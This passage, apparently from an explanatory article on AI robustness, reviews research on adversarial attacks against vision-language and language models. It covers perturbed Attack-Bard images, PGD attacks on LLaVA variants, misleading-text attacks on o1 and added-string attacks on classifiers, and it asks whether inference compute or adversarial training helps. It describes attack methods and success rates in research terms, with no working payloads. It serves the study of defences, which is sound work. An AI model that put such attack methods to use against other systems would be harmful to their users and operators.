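A model can also use more compute when it answers a question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out intermediate steps before answering, and the user or developer can let them write more. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI attacked o1-preview and o1-mini with misleading text. In many tests with a clear right answer, the attack success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, although the researchers hadn't adversarially trained them for these tasks.

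The method worked much less well for images. The researchers tested a version of o1 that accepts images on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs perturbed by up to 16/255. Dong and colleagues had created the perturbations to attack Bard, using several substitute models, so this was a transfer attack on o1. It still succeeded on 46% of images with little reasoning and 39% with the most reasoning tested.

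McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that reasoning can help a model apply an instruction such as "ignore small perturbations", but only if the model still perceives the image well enough to reason about it. They therefore expect inference compute to help more when the attacked image resembles the training data, as it does after adversarial training. They call this the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), an acronym that reflects their prediction that models that are already robust will gain the most.

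In one experiment, the model had to name the shape of a football in a photograph, and a PGD attack tried to make it answer "cube". The prompt told the model to trust the text if the text and picture disagreed, and then stated K times that the ball was round. McDonald and colleagues counted the steps that the attack needed, averaging over the shape, colour and texture of objects in four images:

| Model | Adversarial training | 16/255, K = 0 | 16/255, K = 5 | 64/255, K = 0 | 64/255, K = 5 |
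|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| LLaVA with FARE | Brief, at 2/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Δ²-LLaVA | From the start, at 8/255 | No success in 100 | No success in 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis. Repeating the sentence barely slowed the attack on ordinary LLaVA, but it more than doubled the number of steps the attack needed against Δ²-LLaVA. The FARE model showed a clear gain only at the smaller budget, which is closer to the one it was trained with.

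However, the sentence also gives the model the correct answer. For Δ²-LLaVA, the first copy raised the count from 25.4 to 50.8 steps, and the other four raised it only to 63.2, with standard errors of eight to ten steps. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the information in the sentence, not from the extra compute used to process more copies. The attack may also have been poorly tuned, because its step size was 0.1, which on a scale from 0 to 1 is larger than the whole 16/255 budget.

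McDonald and colleagues also used Attack-Bard, which gives a more familiar measure of accuracy. The models chose among 30 labels, either directly or after writing out a description of the image:

| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| LLaVA with FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
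| Δ²-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

At the paper's 1% threshold, reasoning gave a statistically significant gain on attacked images only for the two adversarially trained models. But ordinary LLaVA gained 6.5 points (p = 0.042), compared with 9.5 points for the FARE model. The difference is six images out of 200, too few to show that adversarial training made reasoning more useful.

The attack didn't lower Δ²-LLaVA's accuracy, so its 11-point gain is probably just the usual benefit of reasoning about a picture it could still recognise. Ordinary LLaVA couldn't always recognise the attacked pictures. It described one photograph of a water bird as a person swimming, and reasoning from that description wouldn't lead to the right species.

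Much larger models weren't protected by their size. Llama-3.2-Vision, with 90 billion parameters, fell from 63.5% on clean images to 27.0% on attacked ones, and reasoning raised this only to 27.5%. Qwen-2.5-VL, with 72 billion, fell from 57.0% to 13.0% and recovered to 18.0%. (They chose among 1,000 labels, so their scores aren't comparable with those in the table.)

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from InternVL 3.5, an open reasoning model whose language model has about 20 billion parameters. McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its image encoder with FARE and made the model reason for a fixed length before classifying Attack-Bard images. Longer reasoning helped little with the original encoder but clearly helped with the fine-tuned one.

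However, the most robust encoders didn't gain the most from longer reasoning. Encoders trained at a budget of 4/255 initially made the model more accurate on attacked images than those trained at larger budgets, but longer reasoning helped them less. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the available gain.

All the Attack-Bard results come from transfer attacks, and the white-box tests used models that don't produce long chains of reasoning. It is still unknown how a reasoning model with a robust encoder would fare against an attacker who computes gradients through both the encoder and the reasoning.

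### The attacker's compute

Attackers can also spend more compute, as Croce and Hein did to search for the best patch position. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) measured how extra compute helps attackers and defenders when the input is text. They attacked classifiers built from language models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters by adding a short string to each input. The first version, from 2024, found that larger models without adversarial training tended to be modestly more robust, though not reliably. The revised version concludes that they aren't consistently more robust. For example, the largest Pythia model resisted attacks far better than the smallest when classifying film reviews, but a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million when detecting spam.

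Extra compute helped the attacker more predictably, with attack success rising smoothly whether or not the model had been adversarially trained. At every model size where Howe and colleagues compared the two sides, doubling the compute of both favored the attacker, though this advantage shrank as the models grew. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough adversarially trained model would take more compute than defending it, but none of the models they tested had reached that point.
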